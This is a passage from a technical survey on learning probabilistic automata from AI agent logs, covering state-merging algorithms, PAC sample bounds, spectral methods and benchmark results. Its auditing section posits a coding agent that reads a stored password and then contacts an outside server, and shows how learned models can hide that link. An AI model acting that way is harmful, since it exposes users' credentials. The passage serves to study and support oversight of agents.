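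A finite machine with enough states would still predict this log well, but its diagram would wrongly suggest that the agent becomes more inclined to search the more it has already searched. Neither version changes its behaviour during a run. Pooling versions with constant submission rates could not explain the rise in the coding agent's rate from 0.3 to 0.6. Such pooling can only make the rate fall over a run, because the runs of versions that submit quickly end sooner.

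The logs do contain enough information to identify sources like this. Denis and Esposito (2004), in *Learning Classes of Probabilistic Automata*, proved that probabilistic automata with hidden state, which can generate the same distributions as hidden Markov models, are also identifiable in the limit with probability one. Denis and colleagues noted in 2006 that an efficient algorithm for the whole class was still missing. Their own algorithm, DEES, avoids the problem by allowing negative weights on transitions. ALERGIA tests whether a node has the same future as an existing state, while DEES tests whether the node's future is a weighted sum of the futures of existing states, to within a tolerance that shrinks as the sample grows.

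For the research agent, two states are then enough. The future after two searches equals 1.8 times the future after one search minus 0.8 times the future after none. For the next step, this gives 1.8 × 0.417 − 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.45, as in the table. DEES runs in polynomial time and also converges with probability one, but an engineer can't interpret a weight of −0.8 as how often the agent does something. Before DEES converges, the machine it learns may give some traces a negative probability, which the user has to correct.

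### What the abstraction erases

If each run's log began with an activity naming the version, "version A" or "version B", a deterministic automaton with three states (a start state and one for each version) would describe the agent exactly. Deleting that activity leaves a source that no finite deterministic automaton can match. An abstraction deletes information in the same way whenever it gives two different log entries the same label.

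The identification theorems apply to the traces after labelling, so they do not guarantee that the labels preserve the distinctions that matter. If an abstraction gives the label "read" both to reading a public file and to reading a password, the learner may converge perfectly on the distribution of the labelled traces, but nobody could use the resulting model to work out how often the agent contacts an outside server after reading a password. Koohestani and colleagues warn that a model may be unsound for verification if the abstraction leaves out variables that affect the agent's available actions or the arguments it passes to tools. They suggest refining the abstraction step by step. If a model checker finds a suspicious path that comes from merging two situations that should be separate, the engineer separates them and repeats the check. For a model learned from logs, this requires keeping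 the raw entries so that the engineer can relabel them.

### Memory and the set of possible traces

Whether a finite automaton can describe an agent also depends on the agent's memory. Koohestani and colleagues divide agents into three types by what the software around the language model can store between steps, and prove what kind of formal language each type's possible traces form. A flight-booking agent illustrates the three types.

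| Memory | Flight-booking example | Set of possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Fixed slots for destination, date and budget | Regular: a finite automaton can recognise it |
| A stack | Pauses the booking to check a calendar, then returns to it; such subtasks can nest | Context-free: recognising it may require a stack |
| Unbounded store | Keeps adding notes and files and can reread any of them | Recursively enumerable: a program can list the traces, but may be unable to decide whether a given trace is possible |

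Conversely, every recursively enumerable set of traces belongs to some agent with an unbounded store. Agents can also change type when they work together. Several agents with bounded memory still have bounded memory as a group, but if they share an unbounded store, the group can compute anything a general-purpose computer can.

State merging always returns a finite automaton, so it can only approximate the last two types. For example, a manager agent might delegate subtasks to any depth, with every call followed later by a matching return. A finite automaton that gives positive probability to such traces at every depth must also give positive probability to some traces in which calls and returns don't match, such as one with a return from a subtask that never began.

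In practice, most agents have step limits and token budgets, which make the set of possible runs finite. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens can have as many as 10^500,000 different contexts. An automaton with a state for each context would be finite, but no log could cover all its states. State merging therefore depends on whether a small number of states can capture the differences that affect the agent's behaviour, and the type of memory alone doesn't determine this.

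The theory requires finite sets of perceptions and actions, so free text and numerical arguments have to be abstracted first. The theorem on regular traces also assumes that every action the software permits has a probability above zero. Koohestani and colleagues add that the prompt also acts as a memory, and that the first two results hold only if no information reaches the model outside the intended memory.

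The abstraction must ensure that two situations with the same abstract state allow the same moves, but the probabilities of those moves can differ. The coding agent can submit or return to editing after any test, so an abstraction with a single test state meets this requirement. The resulting Markov chain, however, has one submission rate for all tests, which is wrong at each of them. To get the probabilities right, the abstract states must also record whatever influences the choice between the permitted moves.

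### Separating the agent from its environment

An agent's log reflects both the agent and its surroundings. In a Markov decision process, the rule that chooses the inputs is called a scheduler. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* gives a three-state process that becomes two different Markov chains under two schedulers. For a deployed agent, the scheduler is the user, along with any tools whose responses count as inputs.

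The environment can even add states that the agent doesn't have. Suppose that the coding agent again submits with probability 0.9 after the user says "finish" and 0.2 after "keep going", whichever test it is. Users say "finish" after one seventh of first tests and four sevenths of later tests. The submission rates are then

first test: 1/7 × 0.9 + 6/7 × 0.2 = 0.3

later tests: 4/7 × 0.9 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 0.6

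These are the rates behind the six-state automaton. The users are more cautious after the agent's first test, but the agent treats all tests alike. If the log leaves out the users' replies, state merging correctly finds two kinds of test state, and an engineer might attribute the users' caution to the agent. If the log includes the replies, an algorithm such as IOALERGIA can learn the agent's responses separately and needs only one test state.

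The distinction matters when the users change. If new users said "finish" after every test, the agent would submit 90% of the time, a rate that appears nowhere in the six-state automaton. The decision process would predict this rate correctly, as long as the agent's responses depended only on the recorded inputs and the original users had sometimes said "finish". Koohestani and colleagues define a trace as a sequence of pairs, each recording what the agent perceived and what it did. Such a trace keeps the information needed to separate the agent's behavior from the users', which a log of tool calls alone lacks.

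### Changing agents and dependent runs

A deployed agent can easily violate the remaining conditions, independence and a fixed distribution. Developers edit prompts, providers replace models, and tools change their behaviour. If a prompt change raises an agent's submission rate after the first test from 0.3 to 0.5 halfway through a log, the learned machine will have a rate of 0.4, which is wrong for both periods. Recording the model version and prompt with each run lets an engineer fit the periods separately, though with fewer traces for each. If the agent keeps changing, there is no single machine to identify, and the frequencies may never converge.

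Runs can also depend on each other. Suppose the coding agent's 200 runs were five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and all five attempts at a task always went the same way. The log would then contain only 40 independent observations. At α = 0.05, ALERGIA would still compare the first and second tests using the threshold for 200 independent runs, 0.21, instead of the correct 0.47. Because the observed difference of 0.30 exceeds 0.21, ALERGIA would create a separate state, which might reflect only the choice of tasks. Real attempts at the same task are rarely identical, so the right threshold will be somewhere between 0.21 and 0.47, but the algorithm cannot determine it from the activities alone.

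An agent that writes notes for its later runs causes a more serious problem, because each run then depends on all the runs before it. The distribution of runs can drift even if the model, prompt and tasks stay the same. Clearing the notes before every run would restore independence, but the log would then describe an agent without its long-term memory.

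## How many traces are needed

State merging recovers the right machine in the limit of infinite data, but an engineer may have only a few hundred runs. The *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework from learning theory deals with finite logs. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and a theorem gives a number of traces sufficient for the learned model to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. A class of machines is PAC-learnable if the number of traces and the computing time needed grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the machine.

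### Estimating probabilities and finding states

If an engineer already knows the coding agent's six states, learning the model only requires counting. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 runs are enough to estimate the submission rate after the first test to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 runs reduce the margin to 0.01. Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, say that this task is relatively simple and that finding an unknown structure is much harder.

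Many traces are needed partly because there are many candidate models. With six states and three activities there are 18 transitions, each of which could lead to any of the six states, so there are about 10¹⁴ ways to connect the states. More data cannot correct a wrong choice of model. A million runs would make the single-test Markov chain's estimate of the submission rate more precise, but the estimate would still be wrong.

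### A machine that hides its states

A large number of candidates makes a problem hard only if there is no shortcut to the right one. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) gave evidence that there is generally no shortcut by building probabilistic automata that contain a well-known hard problem, learning a parity function from noisy examples.

A hypothetical agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin for each, then gives a final verdict. Only some of the questions count toward the verdict. It is "yes" if the number of "yes" answers to those questions is odd and "no" otherwise, except that the agent reverses it in 10% of runs. The log shows all the answers but not which questions count.

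A small automaton of about 200 states describes this agent exactly. It has two parallel tracks of states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A "yes" to a counting question switches tracks, and any other answer moves one step along the same track. The last state on each track gives the corresponding verdict with probability 0.9.

To learn it, an algorithm must work out which questions affect the verdict. Finding only some of them doesn't help, because if even one is left out, the verdict looks like a fair coin flip given the others. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰. Without the 10% of verdicts that are reversed, each run would give an exact equation, and linear algebra would find the set. With them, the known algorithms take more than polynomial time, and learning theorists would still regard a polynomial-time algorithm as a breakthrough.

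If an efficient algorithm could learn an accurate model of the agent, anyone could use the model to solve the noisy parity problem. Given a new list of 100 answers, they would compute the probability of the list followed by "yes" and of the list followed by "no", and the larger probability would give the parity. Kearns and colleagues therefore conclude that if noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all probabilistic automata, even those with only two activities. Their result covers learners whose output can compute a trace's probability, which model checking requires. They left open whether a learner could efficiently produce a program that generates similar traces without computing their probabilities.

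The obstacle is the computing time needed to check 10³⁰ sets, not a lack of data. A thousand runs would almost certainly be enough to identify the counting questions, because the right set would agree with about 90% of the verdicts and every wrong set with about 50%. Balle and colleagues also identify computing time as the obstacle for probabilistic automata in general, citing a proof by Abe and Warmuth that a polynomial number of traces always carries enough information.

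The theorem shows that we cannot expect a guarantee for every automaton of a given size, so a useful guarantee has to assume something more about the machine. It does not show that a particular agent is hard to learn, because few real agents compute parities.

### Distinguishability

The usual extra assumption is that no two states are nearly alike. Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, define it as follows. For each state q, let P_q(s) be the probability that a run now in q continues with exactly the sequence s and then ends. Two states are μ-distinguishable if, for some sequence s,

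|P_q(s) − P_q′(s)| ≥ μ.

The distinguishability of the machine is the largest μ for which this holds for every pair of states. It is 0.3 for the coding agent, whose first-test and later-test states, for example, differ by that much in the probability of submitting immediately. For the agent with 100 questions, it is about 10⁻³⁰. Early in the run, any complete continuation has a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰ from either track, so the two tracks' probabilities cannot differ by more than that.

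Ron, Singer and Tishby showed in 1995 that μ separates the tractable machines from the parity machines, provided no state can occur twice in a run. Their algorithm learns such machines in time polynomial in 1/μ and the usual quantities. The theorem does not cover the coding agent, because the agent loops between editing and testing and so can repeat states.

### The bound of Clark and Thollard

Clark and Thollard extended the result to machines with loops. Their algorithm starts with a single node for the start of a run. In each round it draws N new traces and follows each one through the graph until the trace leaves it. The remainders of the traces that leave by the same exit are a sample of what follows that exit. Once an exit has m₀ remainders, the algorithm compares them with those stored at each existing node. If no sequence's frequency differs by more than μ/2 between the exit's sample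 and a node's, the algorithm connects the exit to that node; if no node matches, it adds a new one.

The cut-off of μ/2 works because m₀ is large enough that every observed frequency is within μ/4 of its true value. Two samples from the same state then differ by less than μ/2, and samples from different states differ by more. The bound depends on six quantities, shown here with values from an example that Castro and Gavaldà later used.

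| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Upper limit on the number of states | 6 |
| \|Σ\| | Number of activities | 2 |
| L | Upper limit on the expected number of remaining steps, from any state | 6 |
| μ | Distinguishability | 0.1 |
| ε | Permitted error, as a Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.1 |
| δ | Permitted probability of failure | 0.1 |

The number of remainders needed at an exit is

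m₀ = max{ (8/μ²) ln(96n|Σ|/(δ′μ)), (1/(2ε₁²)) ln(12n|Σ|(|Σ|+1)/δ′) },

and the number of traces in each round is

N = (4n|Σ|L²(L+1)³/ε₃²) · max{ 2n|Σ|m₀, 4 ln(1/δ′) },

where δ′ = δ/(2(n|Σ|+2)), ε₁ = ε²/(16(|Σ|+1)(L+1)²) and ε₃ = ε/(2(n+1) ln(4(L+1)(|Σ|+1)/ε)). There are at most n|Σ| + 2 rounds.

This is a polynomial, but for the six-state example it comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ traces per round. Distinguishability accounts for little of that. The first term in m₀, which ensures that the algorithm can tell states apart, is about 12,000 visits. The second, which ensures accurate transition probabilities, is about 3 × 10¹¹, because the proof requires each probability to be within four millionths of its true value. Estimating the probabilities is still computationally easier than telling states apart, since it only involves counting. The total is so large because the proof covers the worst possible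 machine of this size and adds a cautious allowance at every step. That many traces is certainly enough, but the figure is not a useful estimate of how many a typical machine needs.

The limit L is needed because of loops. An agent might reach some state in only one run in 1,000 but then stay there for a million steps on average. A log of 100 runs would probably not include this state, even though the average run spends 1,000 steps there. The Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up errors over steps, so a small mistake about this state could outweigh all the other errors. Clark and Thollard prove that no bound is possible for this error measure without some limit on length. Most agents have a step limit, which limits the length.

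### Other ways of measuring error

Palmer and Goldberg (2007), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in terms of Variation Distance*, removed L by measuring error with the variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability between the true and learned models over all traces. A rare group of traces can contribute only a small error, however long the traces are. The algorithm also uses the same traces in every round, as an engineer with a fixed log would have to.

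For the example above, with the permitted failure probability split equally between the two tasks, their formulas give about 280 million traces for finding the states and 3 × 10¹⁷ for estimating the probabilities. Both numbers are still impractical, though the first is much closer to feasible. An error of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in the two measures.

Under the weaker measure, Palmer and Goldberg's algorithm can miss rare behaviour, because it can leave out any state that fewer than a fraction ε/(2n|Σ|) of runs reach, which in the example is one run in 240. Clark and Thollard have to account for rare states because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. They add a "ground node" that stands in for these states and give every transition a small minimum probability.

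The problem becomes almost trivial under a still weaker measure of error, the largest difference in the probability of any single trace. De la Higuera and Oncina showed that the automata are PAC-learnable under this measure. Given enough runs, a list of the observed traces and their frequencies already does well by it, without finding any states. A PAC guarantee under this measure is therefore no evidence that the learned diagram is right.

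### Smaller samples in practice

Clark and Thollard's algorithm needs μ as an input, and nobody knows μ for a real agent. Castro and Gavaldà (2008) removed this requirement in *Towards Feasible PAC-Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*. Their test uses a threshold that shrinks as visits accumulate, like ALERGIA's, so it separates two states as soon as there is enough data to tell them apart. The number of visits it needs still grows as 8/μ² times a logarithm.

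They compare the beginnings of futures as well as complete futures. Suppose one state leads to a search with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, and ten coin-flip choices follow in both cases. The two states then differ by 0.3 in the probability of the first step, but by only 0.3/1,024, or about 0.0003, in the probability of any complete future. *Learnability of Probabilistic Automata via Oracles* (Guttman et al., 2005) had already widened the class of learnable machines in another way, by using a distance that combines the differences over all sequences instead of taking only the largest.

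Castro and Gavaldà tested three small machines with eight to ten states, and 200 to 500 traces were generally enough to find the structure. An earlier algorithm by Gavaldà, Keller and colleagues had needed about 400,000 traces on two of them. For one machine, a simulated maze, the program found the right structure from 300 traces in nine trials out of ten. When it compared only complete futures, it needed about 1,300 traces to succeed more than half the time.

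The test on real behaviour is closer to the situation with agents. It used the web log of a Spanish travel agency, with about 120,000 user sessions and 91 kinds of request. The learned machine had 35 states when trained on 40,000 sessions and 54 when trained on 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. Its fit also improved, as its variation distance from the data fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Two samples of 100,000 sessions from the same learned machine differed from each other by 0.39, so much of the remaining distance was sampling noise.

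### Whether the dependence on μ is avoidable

Real samples are much smaller than the bounds require, but Balle and colleagues showed that no proof for the existing kind of algorithm can do without μ. The result also appears in their journal article *Learning probabilistic automata* (2013). It covers any learner that uses the data only to estimate how far apart the futures after two sets of histories are and how often some event occurs, and that gets no estimate for histories that are too rare. Clark and Thollard's algorithm and its descendants are all learners of this kind.

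The proof again uses parity machines, but without noise. For almost every set of counting questions, an uninformative answer is accurate enough, so each question rules out only a few candidates. The number of questions must therefore grow faster than (1/μ)ᶜ for every c below 1. The best known algorithms need a number of traces proportional to 1/μ², which leaves room for improvement. Noiseless parities are easy to learn with linear algebra, so a method that used the traces in a quite different way could avoid this lower bound.

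### Spectral learning

Spectral learning, the main alternative to state merging, arranges the probabilities of traces in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. If a machine with k states produced the traces, every row is a weighted sum of at most k basic rows. A standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, estimates those basic rows from the observed frequencies, and the algorithm then solves for the transition weights. It doesn't compare or merge pairs of states, so it cannot make an early mistake that later steps build on.

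The research agent that mixes a persistent and a less persistent version shows the advantage. These are the probabilities that it stops after a given total number of searches:

| | No more searches | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| After none | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.086 |
| After one | 0.219 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| After two | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.017 |

The third row is 0.75 times the second minus 0.125 times the first, and each later row follows from the two before it by the same rule. Two states are therefore enough, whereas state merging would keep adding more. Spectral methods can learn hidden Markov models this way, with guarantees that state merging lacks.

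Spectral learning suits an engineer who wants predictions, but its models are hard to read as a description of how the agent proceeds. As with DEES, weights and even estimated probabilities can be negative, and the states are mathematical combinations that need not correspond to any stage of the agent's work. The difficulty of learning also remains. According to Balle and colleagues, the running time of the spectral algorithm of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang depends on a parameter that plays much the same role as μ.

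### From visits to runs

The general bounds are too loose for planning, but the number of visits that a single ALERGIA test needs is easy to work out. Suppose one run in a hundred reaches state A, while every run passes through state B. If A has v visits, B has 100v, and the threshold at α = 0.05 is

1.358 × (1/√v + 1/√(100v)) = 1.49/√v.

If the true difference d equaled the threshold, the test would miss it in about half of all logs. For the test to detect it in 95% of logs, d must exceed the threshold by about 0.83/√v, assuming rates near one half. The test therefore needs v = (2.32/d)² visits.

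| How the two states differ | Visits to A | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.1 at the next step | 540 | 54,000 |
| By 0.01 at the next step | 54,000 | 5.4 million |
| By 0.1 after ten steps that never vary | 540 | 54,000 |
| By 0.1 after one particular series of ten coin-flip choices | 550,000 | 55 million |

Detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs. Delay alone doesn't increase the number of runs needed, as long as the algorithm looks far enough ahead, because every visit to A also reaches the point where the futures diverge. Delay does increase it when the paths branch before that point. Ten two-way choices lead to 1,024 different nodes, and only one visit in 1,024 reaches the node where the futures diverge. The last figure is also an underestimate, because with over a thousand comparisons at α = 0.05, some would probably fail by chance even for identical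 states. An α small enough to prevent this would roughly double the number of runs.

If the difference were the same after all 1,024 series, a test that pooled them would again need only 540 visits. Pooling fails in the parity machine because the difference is positive after half of the series and negative after the other half.

These figures are each for one comparison. Castro and Gavaldà's guarantee covers every comparison the algorithm makes, and for a difference of 0.1 in a six-state machine it requires about 41,000 visits to each state. If one run in a hundred reaches a given state, that many visits takes about four million runs.

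### Why rare behaviour is learned last

An auditor usually cares most about something the agent rarely does. Suppose a coding agent reads a stored password in 1% of its runs and then contacts an outside server in 10% of those. It never contacts one after an ordinary file read, which happens once in every run. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about 100 password reads and 10 contacts.

ALERGIA compares the state after a password read with the state after an ordinary read. Their rates of contact with an outside server differ by 0.10, which is below the threshold of 1.358 × (1/√100 + 1/√10,000), or 0.15, so the states merge unless something else separates them. The merged state has 10 contacts in 10,100 visits, or about 0.1%. That is the correct rate across all runs, but the model no longer links contact to password reads, so it puts the risk after a password read at a hundredth of its true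 value.

The log contains strong evidence of that link. If the two states were the same, the chance that all ten contacts would follow password reads would be about one in 10²⁰. The Hoeffding test does not detect the link because it allows for as much random variation at rates near zero as at rates near one half. An auditor who already suspected the link could find it by counting contacts after each kind of read. The version of ALERGIA with labelled states would also keep the two states separate if the abstraction gave password reads their own label.

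Even with a better test, evidence about a state accumulates only when runs reach it. Estimating the frequency of an event that happens in one run in a thousand takes about 100,000 runs for a relative standard error of 10%. As a log grows, state merging first finds the states that are common and very different from each other, and only later those that are rare or similar to a common one.

By design, the guarantees allow a learned machine to meet its stated accuracy and still contain nothing about the behaviour that the auditor was looking for. A model that left out the server contacts would be wrong by about 0.002 in variation distance, well within an ε of 0.1. Clark and Thollard's ground node would give the rare states shared probabilities that come from smoothing and not from the log. In Castro and Gavaldà's analysis, the algorithm need not decide what to do with a possible new state until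 a minimum share of the traces has reached it.

If the auditor can start the agent directly in the rare situation, 540 visits take 540 runs instead of 54,000. Those runs show what the agent does after reading a password, provided the staged situation resembles the real one. The auditor still needs ordinary logs to estimate how often the agent reaches that situation.

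## Experiments on known machines and the effect of the settings

The bounds in the previous section cover the worst machine of a given size. Experiments on machines with known probabilities show how well the algorithms perform on more typical machines and how much their results depend on the settings.

### The PAutomaC competition

In 2012 the organisers of PAutomaC, the Probabilistic Automata learning Competition, gave contestants traces from 48 randomly built machines and asked them to estimate the probabilities of further traces. A third of the machines were deterministic automata, a third were hidden Markov models, and the rest were general probabilistic automata, in which one activity can lead from a state to several others (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, 2013, *PAUTOMAC*). The machines had 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 activities. Each training set held 20,000 or 100,000 traces, far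 more than most developers have for an agent.

The organisers also tried real data, and the result shows why such tests need a known machine. Nobody knew the true probabilities, so the organisers instead used those of a 3-gram model, which predicts each activity from the two before it. The contestants who did best on these problems had submitted n-gram models, and the organisers left the real data out of their analysis.

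For each problem, contestants assigned probabilities to about 1,000 distinct test traces. The score was

2^(−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)),

where P(x) is the true probability of trace x and Q(x) is the submitted one, each rescaled to add up to one over the test traces. Lower is better. The true probabilities give the lowest possible score, which ranged from 4.1 to 168.3 depending on the problem. The rescaling means that a model which halved the probability of every test trace would lose nothing. The competition did not score the states of the learned machines, so its results concern the probabilities of whole traces and not whether a diagram is right.

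Chihiro Shibata and Ryo Yoshinaka won with Gibbs sampling. Their program repeatedly samples the hidden states behind each trace, given the current estimates of everything else, and averages the resulting probabilities over many rounds. It came within 0.1 of the lowest possible score on every problem but needed a lot of computing time. Mans Hulden came second with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts with random probabilities on a machine of fixed size and adjusts them step by step to make the traces more likely.

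David Llorens's team finished third, two points behind Hulden, with a version of ALERGIA. At each step it considered every possible merge between a red and a blue node and made the one that passed the most Hoeffding tests. Verwer and colleagues conclude that this method beat the winners on the deterministic machines, and they recommend state merging when the source is known to be deterministic. The individual scores support a weaker claim, since Llorens's team beat the winners on nine of the sixteen deterministic problems, each time by less than 0.01, and trailed by between 0.15 and 0.69 on three of the other seven.

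The spectral method did well on many problems but badly on machines with few transitions. On one deterministic machine it scored 100.7, where the lowest possible score was 62.8. It was no more reliable than ALERGIA here, even though it avoids the early merging mistakes that ALERGIA can make. The coding agent's automaton also has few transitions, since at most two activities can follow any of its states.

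Verwer and colleagues also suggest a way to tell what kind of machine produced a log. When the ALERGIA-based method won a problem, there was an 80% chance that the true machine was deterministic. An engineer could fit both a deterministic automaton and a model with hidden states, then compare them on traces that neither was fitted to. If the model with hidden states predicts clearly better, the deterministic automaton's states may not correspond to anything in the agent.

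### FlexFringe on the same problems

Verwer and Hammerschmidt later ran five merging methods from FlexFringe on all 48 problems. The table shows the number of problems on which each method came within 2% of the lowest possible score, with three competition entries for comparison.

| Method | Deterministic machines (of 16) | Other machines (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling (competition winner) | 16 | 32 |
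| ALERGIA with evidence scores (Llorens) | 15 | 26 |
| 3-gram baseline | 0 | 5 |
| ALERGIA as published in 1994 | 1 | 7 |
| ALERGIA with FlexFringe's improvements | 15 | 20 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 14 | 21 |
| MDI | 10 | 17 |
| Akaike's criterion | 16 | 27 |

The original ALERGIA did worse than the 3-gram baseline on 24 of the 48 problems, even though it had at least 20,000 traces for each. Verwer and Hammerschmidt think the likely reason is bad merges among rarely visited nodes. Their improved version processes the most visited blue node first, sets rare nodes aside and combines rare activities before testing. It took 20 minutes to run on all 48 training sets, using a single processor thread and the default α of 0.01. The three changes were made together, so the results do not show how much each one helped.

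Akaike's criterion did best of the five, which its implementers had not expected from earlier results. The likelihood-ratio test usually did almost as well but sometimes did much worse. For one machine with 64 states and 21 activities, the test scored 43.0 and Akaike's criterion scored 22.6, where lower is better and the lowest possible score was 20.0. The MDI results are for a faster approximation, because the exact divergence takes too long to compute at every merge.

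The last column of the table matters most for agents, since nobody knows in advance whether an agent's log comes from a deterministic source. With tens of thousands of traces, the best merging method still failed to meet the 2% mark on 5 of the 32 machines with hidden states, while Gibbs sampling met it on all 32. But Gibbs sampling averages over many possible machines, so it does not give engineers a single diagram to read.

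### Passive merging against active learning

The PAutomaC machines take no inputs, but Markov decision processes do, and a learner that can choose them has an advantage over one that only reads logs. *L based learning of Markov decision processes extended version* (Tappler et al., 2021) measures this advantage. Its active learner can restart the system any number of times and chooses inputs that lead towards rarely observed situations. The paper compares it with IOALERGIA, which was given traces with the same total number of steps but randomly chosen inputs.

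Two of the systems were maps on which a robot moves from tile to tile. The robot observes only the terrain under it, whether it has hit a wall and whether it has reached the goal. On some terrains it may slip diagonally. The third system was a protocol in which two processes flip coins to reach agreement. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. Each probability is the highest that any rule for choosing inputs can achieve.

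| System and property | True value | Active learner | IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map (2.1 million steps): number of states | 35 | 35 | 19.9 |
| Goal within 11 steps | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.211 |
| Second map (3.0 million steps): number of states | 72 | 72 | 33.1 |
| Goal within 14 steps | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.023 |
| Coin protocol (0.8 million steps): number of states | 272 | 164 | 94 |
| Both processes finish with tails | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.637 |
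| The processes finish with different results | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |

On the maps, IOALERGIA found about half of the states and greatly underestimated the chance of reaching the goal. Its model of the second map implies that the robot almost never arrives in time, but a well-steered robot does so 93% of the time. Merging states probably causes the underestimate. If the model treats two tiles of the same terrain as one state, no rule can choose different moves for them, so the model lacks any route that requires different moves on those tiles.

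The data also contributed, because IOALERGIA had as many steps in total as the active learner but very few from near the goal. Its traces averaged only eight steps, and a robot that picks one of four directions at random makes a particular series of ten moves about once in a million attempts. The experiment therefore compares two ways of collecting data as well as two algorithms. Users steer towards their own goals, so a log from real use would cover the usual routes better than random inputs do, but it might not cover the unusual ones at all.

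Choosing the inputs did not always help. In the coin protocol, both learners gave probability zero to an outcome with a true probability of 0.107, because reaching that outcome usually takes a very long run. IOALERGIA's estimate of the probability that both processes finish with tails was slightly closer to the true value than the active learner's, and it took under two seconds, while the active learner took over an hour.

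AALpy's developers later repeated the comparison on six systems with an improved active learner. They gave IOALERGIA between 280,000 and 1.6 million random traces per system, while the active learner used between 36,000 and 620,000. The active learner's average error on the tested properties was between 0.005 and 0.04. IOALERGIA's was 0.018 on a messaging protocol, close to the active learner's 0.015, but ranged from 0.10 to 0.67 on the other five systems. On the 72-state map, IOALERGIA's average error was 0.16, compared with 0.66 in the results of Tappler et al. for the same four properties. Since both experiments used so much data, the size of this gap suggests that the implementation or its settings matter a great deal.

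Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, also report that active learning does better overall, but they cite the experiments of Tappler et al., so this is not independent evidence. They add that active learners of this kind restart the system so often that they sample its first states far more than necessary. Agent logs have the same bias, because every run passes through the beginning and few reach any particular later situation.

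IOALERGIA can also do worse than another passive method, Baum-Welch. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) compares the two on another map of this kind. At α = 0.05, IOALERGIA produced a 10-state machine that fitted the training traces less well than the Baum-Welch model did and gave probability zero to some observed sequences. With enough data, IOALERGIA would have found the true machine.

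### What a given number of visits can separate

The size of ALERGIA's threshold helps explain much of this. If two nodes have n visits each, the Hoeffding test separates them only if some observed frequency differs between them by at least 2√(½ ln(2/α))/√n.

| Visits to each node | α = 0.95 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.46 | none | none | none |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
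| 100 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

"None" means that the threshold is above 1. At α = 0.05, two nodes with seven visits each will merge even if they have no activity in common. If one of the nodes has very many visits, the thresholds are about half as large, so a difference of about 0.30 is enough to separate a node with 20 visits from a frequently visited state.

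The number of visits matters much more than α. Lowering α 500-fold, from 0.05 to 0.0001, raises the threshold by only 64%, the same effect as losing 63% of the visits. In a log of a few hundred runs, most nodes beyond the first few steps have fewer than 100 visits, so ALERGIA will miss most differences between them at any conventional α. Raising α to 0.95 separates more nodes, but the test then offers almost no protection against separating nodes because of chance differences.

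The direction of the setting differs between algorithms and is easy to get wrong. In the Hoeffding test, a smaller α merges more. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) uses AALERGIA, a variant from Aalborg University, to learn Markov chains. AALERGIA's parameter is ε, and a larger value merges more because ε widens the tolerance itself. The letter alone does not show the direction, since Tappler et al. also write ε for IOALERGIA's setting but treat it as a counterpart of α. They set it to 10,000 divided by the total number of steps, or about 0.005 for the first map. The simplest check is to run the program at two values, since the one that merges more returns fewer states.

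### Choosing the merge parameter

An engineer can run the learner at several values of α and score the resulting machines, rather than fixing α in advance. Akaike's criterion gives each machine the score 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of transitions and L is the probability of the whole log under the machine. A lower score is better. The table shows the scores of three machines for the coding agent's 200 runs, assuming a submission rate of 0.6 after every later test.

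| Machine | Transitions | ln L | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states, from α = 0.05 | 7 | −279.2 | 572.4 |
| Six states, with the loop returning to the first edit, from α = 0.005 | 7 | −288.6 | 591.2 |
| One state per activity, plus start | 4 | −299.1 | 606.2 |

The correct machine scores best on the criterion. The criterion also reveals the mistake at α = 0.005, which neither replay fitness nor the number of states revealed. The Bayesian information criterion, which replaces 2k with k times the logarithm of the sample size and so favours smaller machines, ranks the three machines in the same order.

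The alternative is to hold back some of the traces and choose the machine that predicts them best. Shibata and Yoshinaka chose their number of states this way, using ten-fold cross-validation. They split the traces into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. This avoids having to count parameters, which is useful because the right count is often unclear.

Holding back runs causes two problems when the log is small. If the engineer holds back 50 of the coding agent's 200 runs, sampling noise will make the second machine in the table look better than the first about one time in seven. Training on the remaining 150 runs also raises the threshold between the first and third tests to 0.32 at α = 0.05. The observed difference is 0.31, so ALERGIA now makes a mistake at α = 0.05 that it made on the full log only at α = 0.005. An information criterion is probably the better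 choice for logs of this size, and its results on PAutomaC support that.

If the algorithm merges nodes in a bad order and so doesn't produce the correct machine at any α, both methods will give the best score to a wrong machine among the candidates.

### Merge order and rarely visited nodes

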